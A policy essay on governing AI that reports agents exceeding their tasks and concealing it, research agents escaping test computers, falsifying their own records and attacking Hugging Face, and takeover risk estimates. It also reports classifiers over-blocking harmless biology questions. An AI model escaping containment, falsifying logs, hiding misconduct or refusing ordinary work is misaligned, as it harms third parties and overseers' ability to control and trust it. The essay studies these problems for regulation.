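The 18 test cases are the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Of the 21 incidents from Anthropic, 13 involve Mythos Preview, 7 involve Opus 4.7 and 1 involves Opus 4.6. METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so a company that publishes more will have more entries, and Anthropic's total doesn't show that its models behave worse than others. The list also doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

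In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and acted to conceal it. In five, the concealment could have fooled even a user who looked closely, which is the problem the accountancy firm faces. A Claude model did part of the grading, so the finer differences in severity deserve some caution.

METR found that no agent in the collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The July attack makes this less reassuring, because developers who rely on logs need them to be accurate. The agents in that attack researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found successful, though small, falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

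A model may also plan around the test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how its trainers or testers will score it. In July some agents read the published paper and code behind the test and planned around them, but misjudged the scorer. A model that correctly identified a safety test and behaved well only for that reason would give its developer false confidence.

The broadest assessment of internal models so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents running on these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to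 start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

That assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove private information from the report. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its work relies on good relationships with the companies. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing access.

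### Ordinary engineering or a coming takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. They would use methods familiar from other kinds of engineering. A company can monitor a system, give it access only to what its task requires, and add an automatic cut-off, as stock exchanges did after a sudden crash in 2010. On this view, an accountancy agent that cannot post entries is fairly safe even if it is misaligned.

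The July attack gives this view some support. OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test when run with the software and instructions the company uses for ChatGPT. The attack happened partly because OpenAI had left these ordinary protections off. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the attack possible. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) considered the attack far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear.

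But the attack also fits badly with the essay's claim that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. A model that OpenAI was still studying damaged another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the model by giving it tools and a route to other computers, but they would then be conceding that a developer can create the danger without releasing anything.

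Some ordinary precautions also failed. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

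Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In a takeover, as he describes it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as people do today, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the American military.

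He has given several figures, which measure different things:

- He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- If nothing slows development, he sees a one in three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Such a system might be able to take over without doing so.
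- If companies press ahead as fast as they can, he thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Christiano replies to the engineers that their methods work only while people are more capable than the system they are guarding. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that would leave people little chance of controlling it. He thinks that fixing reward hacks should help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

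Nobody can check these odds against a record of past takeovers, and other experts would give far lower ones. Both sides can cite the events of July. The engineers are probably right that good monitoring would have stopped those agents, but that is weak evidence that it would stop much more capable ones, particularly since these had already begun to interfere with their own records. The dispute is mainly about how long ordinary engineering will be enough, and regulators can't settle that by looking at present models alone.

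### What the law now reaches

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also covers development before release, as long as the model is going to be put on the market.

The Act has a gap for models that stay in the laboratory. Under Article 55, a developer must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Next Web points out that these duties begin once a model is placed on the market, and OpenAI never marketed the research model that did most of the damage. The European rules may apply to the smaller part that GPT-5.6 Sol agents played.

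California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk. The developer decides how thorough the assessment is, since it writes its own framework.

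Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on this scale |
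| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last part is arguable because the agents falsified some records and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer for the state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the gap arose from amendments to the bill, which limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

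Requiring reports only after harm occurs defeats much of the purpose of reporting. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the next one may be a crash. An AI agent that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone is a similar near miss, and other developers could learn from it. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary can't include incidents that nobody had to report.

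After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Enforcing the existing duties may be just as important. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. The July attack also supports the argument in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency is not enough by itself. OpenAI had information in May that could have led it to act, but nobody outside the company could insist that it do so.

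### Duties to test and disclose, or a restriction

Banning the release of the July model would have prevented nothing, because OpenAI never planned to release it. A release ban denies the public a model's benefits but lets the developer keep using it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers would get. That makes it a very poor response to misalignment that shows up inside the company.

A restriction on internal use gives up much less benefit for the protection it provides. When a company shuts down a research model that nobody else has, no pupil or hospital loses a tool. OpenAI did this voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. It reported significant costs and delays, and the public will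 bear some of these if useful models arrive later. But in the invented example where a ban on a public model gave up 100 units of benefit, halting one internal model for a few weeks might give up two or three, so a fairly small expected harm would be enough to justify the halt.

The present evidence therefore supports starting with compulsory duties for developers, which would place almost no burden on users. Developers should have to look for harmful tendencies during training, monitor the agents they use internally, and report near misses. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

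They also need enforcement power behind them, because in July the test went on despite the warnings. A regulator should be able to halt a particular internal model when its developer cannot show that it has the model under control. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed orders against internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have met that standard until it was too late for an order to help.

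The developer of a released model with a hidden fault should normally have to warn customers and either repair the fault or switch off the affected function until it is repaired. Withdrawing the whole model makes sense only if the fault is severe and the developer can't isolate it. If the model is open-weight, the developer may only be able to issue a warning.

People who accept Christiano's odds will want much more than this. He proposes that AI companies stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models' weights and their research secrets. That would heavily restrict developers and could delay medicines and much else, but people could keep using the models they already have.

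## What control lists for chemicals and exports can teach

Withdrawing a model takes away everything it can do. Laws on chemicals, explosives and exports rarely prohibit every use of a product, although the products they cover can kill people. A water company can buy chlorine and a farmer can buy ammonium nitrate, on conditions that depend on the amount, the strength, the buyer and the purpose. Governments have tried to apply such conditions to software, with much less success.

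### Three schedules and a general rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and binds nearly every country. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and medicines, so the drafters could not simply ban them. Instead, they combined a set of lists with a general rule.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of toxic chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, sets criteria for listing that take account of how dangerous a chemical is and how much legitimate use it has. The convention's Verification Annex sets quantity thresholds, which are higher for chemicals with more legitimate use.

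| Schedule | Legitimate use | Example | Main quantity thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A country may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes but also a precursor of mustard gas | Plants must declare more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
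| 3 | Often on a large commercial scale | Phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics | Plants must declare production of more than 30 tonnes a year |

A plastics company can make thousands of tonnes of phosgene if it declares the production and admits inspectors, but nobody can run a commercial sarin plant of any size.

The general rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that aren't on any schedule. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control. The schedules determine which chemicals companies must declare and inspectors must check, but they don't define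 chemical weapons.

Chlorine isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and a water company can lawfully keep tonnes of it. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, and that use made it a chemical weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England that year wasn't on a schedule either. The convention's members added its chemical family to Schedule 1 in 2019, but the convention had already banned its use as a weapon.

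Quantity is also evidence of purpose. A laboratory that tests antidotes may need a few grams of a nerve agent. If inspectors find 200 kg there, they can reject antidote testing as the explanation without knowing what anyone intended.

### Hydrogen peroxide at 12%

Explosives law also sets limits by concentration, which the convention mostly does not do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers ordinary products that criminals can turn into homemade explosives. As adopted, it lets anyone buy hydrogen peroxide, a bleach and disinfectant, at up to 12% by weight. A member state may license members of the public to buy it at up to 35%. Above that, only businesses and professionals with a demonstrable need can have it.

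When choosing such limits, EU lawmakers considered how serious the threat was, how much the substance was traded, and whether some concentration would still serve legitimate users while making a bomb significantly harder to produce. They allowed no licences where they saw no legitimate use by the public above the limit, which was the case for five of the nine restricted substances, including ammonium nitrate. Farmers can still buy it as professionals, however small their farms.

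Licence applicants must show a real need for the substance. Officials also consider whether a weaker product would do, where the applicant will store the substance, and any criminal convictions. Sellers check the licence and proof of identity at every sale. They ask professional customers about their trade and the intended use, and judge whether the two match. For example, a furniture restorer might need a few litres of strong peroxide to bleach wood, but an accountant would have no plausible reason to order 400 litres.

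The lightest duty covers nine more substances, including acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers. Anyone may buy them, but a seller who judges a purchase suspicious must report it within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

Most people who clean a wound or remove nail polish never notice the European Union's controls on explosives precursors, so the controls inconvenience the public very little. It is harder to establish how much they protect the public. The EU adopted the current rules because its 2013 rules had not adequately kept precursors from criminals.

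### Encryption, where the limit was on strength

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s also had a kind of concentration limit. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992, the US government gave quick export approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape produced a 128-bit version of its web browser, then the market leader, for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

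The weaker encryption allowed for export failed to protect its users. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days using spare time on other people's computers. Officials then allowed 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, on certain conditions. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

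Diluted peroxide still cleans a wound, because cleaning takes a lower concentration than making a bomb. Encryption is different, because a shop protecting its customers' card numbers and a criminal hiding from the police both need a code that nobody can break. Any limit on encryption strength low enough to help the intelligence services therefore also helped thieves.

The controls were also hard to enforce against copying. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing printed encryption programs but refused permission for a disk with the same programs on it, even though anyone abroad could type them in from the book. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

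Officials had already made exceptions for some trusted buyers, including banks. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of encryption of any strength to private users in most countries after a technical review. Programmers could post source code online if they told the government where it was. The earlier controls may still have helped intelligence agencies for a while, because many people abroad had only weak encryption.

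In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the policy, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys. An attacker could trick modern browsers into using them, so the old restriction was endangering Americans too.

### Intrusion software, where the definition was too wide

The next attempt targeted spyware, which companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling to governments. In 2012 researchers identified Gamma's FinFisher in emails sent to Bahraini activists. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinated their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods.

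To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it would run instructions from outside. The control covered the systems for making, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not cover the intrusion software itself, so a victim could carry an infected phone abroad without a licence.

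This described spyware fairly accurately, but it also described the work of people who defend computers. Security companies sell penetration-testing tools, which break into a network at its owner's request to find weak points. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program to prove it is real and sends an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country.

The US Commerce Department's draft rule, published in May 2015, would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that exploited previously unknown flaws. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Criminals could have been using a flaw while a company waited for permission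 to explain it to a foreign engineer.

The department abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the control. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also changed a broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software to the narrower "command and control".

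The United States issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The rule lets companies send most of the covered products to most countries without a licence. This exemption has limits for governments and some private buyers in countries of concern. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission.

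The technical definition changed little, so the improvement came mainly from adding conditions about buyers and purposes. A penetration tester and a spy may use identical code, but only the tester has the owner's consent. Rules on AI will face the same difficulty wherever attackers and defenders need the same ability, such as finding software flaws.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States applied export controls to AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mostly covered advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau feared that such models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It also expected large benefits for healthcare, education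 and food supply when trustworthy organisations used the models securely.

The US export control on model weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A developer would have needed a licence or an exemption to send the weights abroad. The rule was far narrower than a ban on the model, because foreign customers, such as a French hospital with a chatbot, could still have used the model through an interface that gave them answers and not weights.

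The export control on model weights was also meant to be hard to evade. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it covered weights produced abroad, whatever their destination, if the data centre relied on certain American-controlled technology. Such a model was still covered if someone fine-tuned it or compressed it by storing its weights less precisely.

The 2025 US export control on AI model weights did not apply to open-weight models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. This second exemption was a crude test of marginal risk, since restricting a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. The open-weight exemption meant that a developer could avoid licensing by publishing its model's weights, the kind of release officials would find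 hardest to reverse.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General that November to decide whether the press release was a "rule". It also says companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. The episode is a poor test of controls on weights, because most of the controversy was about chips and no company ever had to apply for a licence under the rule.

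American policy has continued to treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. In August 2026 the government finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and leaked details suggest it excludes open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models.

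### Which conditions carry over to AI

Each of the older conditions has some equivalent for AI, but none fits as well as it does for chemicals.

| Condition | In the older laws | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tonnes of phosgene | Training compute, or requests per user | One copy of the weights contains every ability |
| Concentration | Peroxide at 12% | A weaker model, or one with a subject blocked | Some honest users need full strength |
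| Identifiable buyer | A licence, or a company's tax number | A verified account | Anyone can download open weights |
| Declared purpose | A statement from the customer | A statement from the user | There is little to check it against |
| Inspection | Visits to plants, samples, sales records | Audits of a developer's logs and tests | Nobody sees what happens on a private computer |

Identifying the buyer is the part of chemical and export controls that carries over best to AI. A company that runs its own model can ask customers for a name, an employer and a reason, much as a chemical supplier does, and can check these details once a year instead of at every request. Inspection also works reasonably well for these companies, because they keep records of what customers ask, but neither method works for open-weight models.

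Limits based on strength, like concentration limits for chemicals, are useful when harmful use takes more capability than ordinary use. Most students don't need a model's advanced virology, just as a cleaner doesn't need strong peroxide. But a hospital's security team needs a capable model, as the shop needed strong encryption. If its model can find only easy flaws, the team will miss harder ones that attackers with better tools could find.

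### Why a model has no quantity

A substance does more harm in larger amounts, and people use it up. A militia with two tonnes of chlorine can attack more towns than one with 20 kg, and once it has released the gas it needs more. A model's weights aren't used up, and one copy can provide the same information as a thousand. Extra copies let people run more jobs at once, which matters for a large cyberattack, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one copy.

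Stocktaking also can't detect copying. Suppose a plant buys 10 tonnes of a precursor, and its records show that 9.7 tonnes went into finished products. An inspector can ask what happened to the other 300 kg. But if a spy copies a developer's model weights, the original file is still there, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The developer may still notice an unusual transfer of data.

Border controls are also less useful for AI models. A WTO document on the convention's trade rules defines the export of a scheduled chemical as its physical movement out of a country's territory. Customs officers can open a container of chemical drums, but they have no similar chance to inspect model weights that a developer sends to a foreign data centre over the internet.

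The 2025 rule used a quantity, training compute, but this measures the work that went into making a model. It is more like a chemical plant's electricity bill than the amount of poison in its warehouse. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can contain very different information about viruses, particularly if one developer removed the dangerous material from the training data.

The most serious loss in moving from chemicals to AI models is evidence about purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, inspectors can compare a laboratory's stated purpose with the amount of a chemical it holds. When a user tells an AI company that a question about toxins is for a safety course, the request looks the same whether or not that is true.

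Biological weapons control already faced a version of this problem. According to the U.S. government's article-by-article analysis of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the older Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. But microbes multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock within days. The biological convention has no inspectorate comparable to the OPCW, and governments rely more on controlling who may work with dangerous organisms and where.

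### Possible substitutes

Access tiers could serve some of the same purposes as the three schedules. A developer might offer most abilities to everyone, some only to customers with a verified identity, and a few only to vetted laboratories. Companies already do this, under the name "trusted access". Developers could assign abilities to tiers as the schedules assign chemicals, by considering legitimate use as well as danger. Help with making a known nerve agent would go in the strictest tier because almost nobody needs it. Help with finding software flaws would go in a lower tier, even if it could cause great damage, because millions of programmers can use it to protect people.

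For an AI model, usage volume is the closest equivalent to a quantity of a chemical. Suppose each unvetted account may run 200 automated security scans a day, and an attacker needs 20,000 to find a way into a particular kind of hospital system. The attacker would need 100 days with one account, or 100 accounts to finish in a day. If each account required proof of identity, that many would be difficult to open and easy to notice. A programmer checking their own website would never reach the limit, and a security company could apply for a higher one.

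Volume limits are much weaker against harms that require only a few good answers. Someone stuck on one step of making a weapon might ask five questions in a month, fewer than a diligent student would. Developers could still look for suspicious combinations of requests, as sellers of explosives precursors do with purchases. An attacker could then divide the questions among several companies' models, so the companies would have to share reports. Under the EU rules, sellers report to a national contact point, which can connect purchases from different shops. People's questions are more private than their chemical purchases, so a government would need to strictly limit who could see the reports.

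A third substitute is a list of restricted tasks, such as designing new nerve agents or making a virus spread more easily. The model would remain available for everything else. Like the convention's schedules, the list should accompany a general prohibition, in this case on using any model to make a weapon, so that a harmful request would not be lawful merely because nobody had listed it. If the prohibition depended on the user's purpose, honest users such as a toxicologist studying an antidote would not break it, although they might still have to prove who they were.

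All three substitutes depend on a company that runs the model and can check its users. A government that allows publication of a model with dangerous chemical knowledge would therefore rely heavily on the chemical controls, and AI is beginning to weaken these too.

### Toxic molecules on no list

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March by a working group of its scientific advisers, warns that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools can search such molecules quickly. In a widely cited study, researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxicity, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons.

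These were predictions, so an attacker would still have to choose a molecule, make it and confirm that it worked. But the group also thinks AI could identify ways to make known weapons from precursors that are not on any schedule. A supplier who checks orders only against the schedules would not flag an order for those precursors.

Under the general purpose criterion, a new poison is legally a chemical weapon from the moment somebody makes it to hurt people, whether or not it has a name. The difficulty is detecting it, because suppliers, customs officers and safety classifiers need something more specific to look for than bad intentions. They could screen for predicted toxicity instead of names, but many pesticides and cancer drugs are toxic by design, so a screen that caught most new poisons would also stop a lot of legitimate research.

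Cloud laboratories create a further gap. These companies run automated experiments that customers design over the internet, so a customer may never buy a precursor or touch any equipment. The working group warns that monitoring purchases may then provide "only a partial picture". However, regulators could inspect the laboratories themselves. The group cites a RAND study that identified only 15 organisations running them, and inspecting 15 organisations is far easier than monitoring everyone with a chemistry model on a laptop.

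The OPCW group discusses measures for suppliers of AI chemistry tools that resemble those for sellers of peroxide. A supplier could verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, their employer and purpose. It could also block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test a tool for dangerous abilities before offering it. Some suppliers check users little or not at all, and others publish tools that anyone can install. The group also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use, such as unusual patterns of queries or rapid work on new precursors with no evident commercial or research reason.

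The OPCW cannot impose any of this because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It can advise suppliers and its member states, which would have to write the rules. The EU regulation is a model for responding quickly. A member state with reasonable grounds to suspect an unlisted substance can restrict it immediately, and the European Commission then examines the decision and can have it reversed. A list of restricted AI tasks could work the same way. A developer or regulator could add a task immediately, and someone else would then review whether the danger justified the loss to honest users.

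The working group also recommends that the OPCW use AI to map dangerous chemicals similar to the known ones before an attacker does. Attackers would have reason to steal this map, and publishing it so that suppliers could check their orders would give attackers a list of new poisons. The OPCW might therefore have to give suppliers screening software that flags an order without revealing which molecule triggered the flag.

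## Restricting dangerous subjects inside a general-purpose model

A list of restricted AI tasks is useful only if developers can stop a model from doing those tasks without weakening its other abilities. They have five main methods for doing this, and only one works reasonably well once the model's weights are public.

### Five ways to withhold an ability

Data filtering happens before training. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject, such as papers on making viruses more contagious, from the training text so that the model has little to learn the subject from.

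After a model's initial training, a developer can teach it to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. This makes the model less likely to answer, although the knowledge stays in its weights. A related technique, unlearning, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at a subject it has already learned.

The other methods don't change the model's weights. A developer can add a safety classifier and relax it for vetted users, an approach called trusted access. With fallback, a less capable model answers requests the classifier blocks, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

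| Method | Who loses the ability | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Everyone | The gap mostly remains, but users can supply some of the missing knowledge |
| Training to refuse or forget | Everyone who can't get past it | Users can usually undo it with a little fine-tuning |
| Safety classifier | Anyone whose request it flags | Users can run the model without it |
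| Fallback | The same people, but only in part | Users have no reason to keep it |
| Trusted access | Anyone the developer hasn't vetted | Nobody needs to apply |

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Earlier methods, which altered a finished model, had difficulty withstanding more than a few dozen steps. Filtering caused no observed damage to unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, and they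 were far smaller than today's frontier models.

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data denies that knowledge to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, and the developer can't restore it for the researchers without more training. Filtering may also fail to remove abilities that come from general reasoning. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos 5 to predict which virus shells would assemble, yet the model beat specialised programs at the task. Removing every document about that task might have changed little. Filtering looks even less promising for computer security, because a model that learns to program well also learns much of what it needs to find security flaws.

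A regulator worried about an open-weight model can therefore ask for only one fairly durable safeguard, which the developer must apply before training begins. A company that keeps its weights private has more safeguards to choose from.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. At its launch on 9 June 2026, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for selected defenders and planned to lift the biology safeguards for a small number of researchers.

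Apart from a few weeks when the US government restricted both models, anyone could use Fable 5 for nearly everything. Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, but Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. The overall rate can be this low because few people ask about those subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology or chemistry, and that the classifiers divert 27 of those and 10 of the other 970. The rate is then 3.7% overall but 90% for sessions about biology or chemistry.

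*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test of what Anthropic was blocking. The model was given 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

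The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the testers chose. With so few questions, the difference between biology and virology could also be due to chance. But the classifier would have been very unlikely to block all 15 school biology questions unless it was blocking most questions of that kind, probably more than three quarters of them.

### The safety margin

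Anthropic blocked these questions on purpose. It places requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. A perfectly accurate classifier could start blocking exactly where dual-use requests begin, but Anthropic set the boundary well inside the harmless range. The classifier therefore also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, in a zone Anthropic calls a safety margin.

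The margin is useful because attackers disguise what they want. A request reworded to look like coursework may fall just on the harmless side of an exact boundary, but a wide margin would still catch it. The margin also allows for the classifier's mistakes, which are most likely near the boundary.

Anthropic's other reason was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and programmers and lawyers would have gone without it because of a danger in biology. The broad block was less restrictive than that delay, but it was hard on biologists, who bore nearly all of the burden.

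### What users complained about

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and one user wrote that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, describes a backlash over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions. Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery, among other uses.

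Some complaints were about how fallback works. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger one without mentioning biology. Anthropic explains these rules in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Software companies that connect to the model directly have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops. If one AI agent in a team hits such a block, the whole job may fail.

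Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has produced anything, to discourage organised attempts to probe the safeguards. Honest users may therefore pay for a refusal too. Anthropic does not charge for early blocks in computer security, where it admits false positives are more common.

Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates even on routine tasks. None of the 15 computer-security exam questions was blocked, which suggests that the classifier reacted more to the practical work security teams need help with than to textbook knowledge.

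### A million biology sessions

False positives outnumber correct blocks partly because attackers are rare. Suppose ten out of a million biology sessions with a model are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It would block about ten malicious sessions and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 2,000 blocked sessions would be malicious.

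If the developer cuts false positives by 85% and the classifier still catches 99% of attackers, it blocks about 3,000 harmless sessions. The first two rows of the table use a far cruder classifier, closer to the one Fable 5 had at launch.

| Share of harmless sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked | Harmless blocks for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900,000 | About 91,000 |
| 13.5% (85% fewer) | 135,000 | About 14,000 |
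| 2% | 20,000 | About 2,000 |
| 0.3% (85% fewer) | 3,000 | About 300 |

Wrongly blocking 20,000 people to stop ten malicious sessions may be proportionate. If each wrong block wastes ten minutes, the total is about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Suppose that each malicious session, if the classifier let it through, had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed 1,000 people. The ten sessions together would then cause one expected death. Most people would accept the lost time to prevent that, and after the 85% cut the loss would be only 500 hours.

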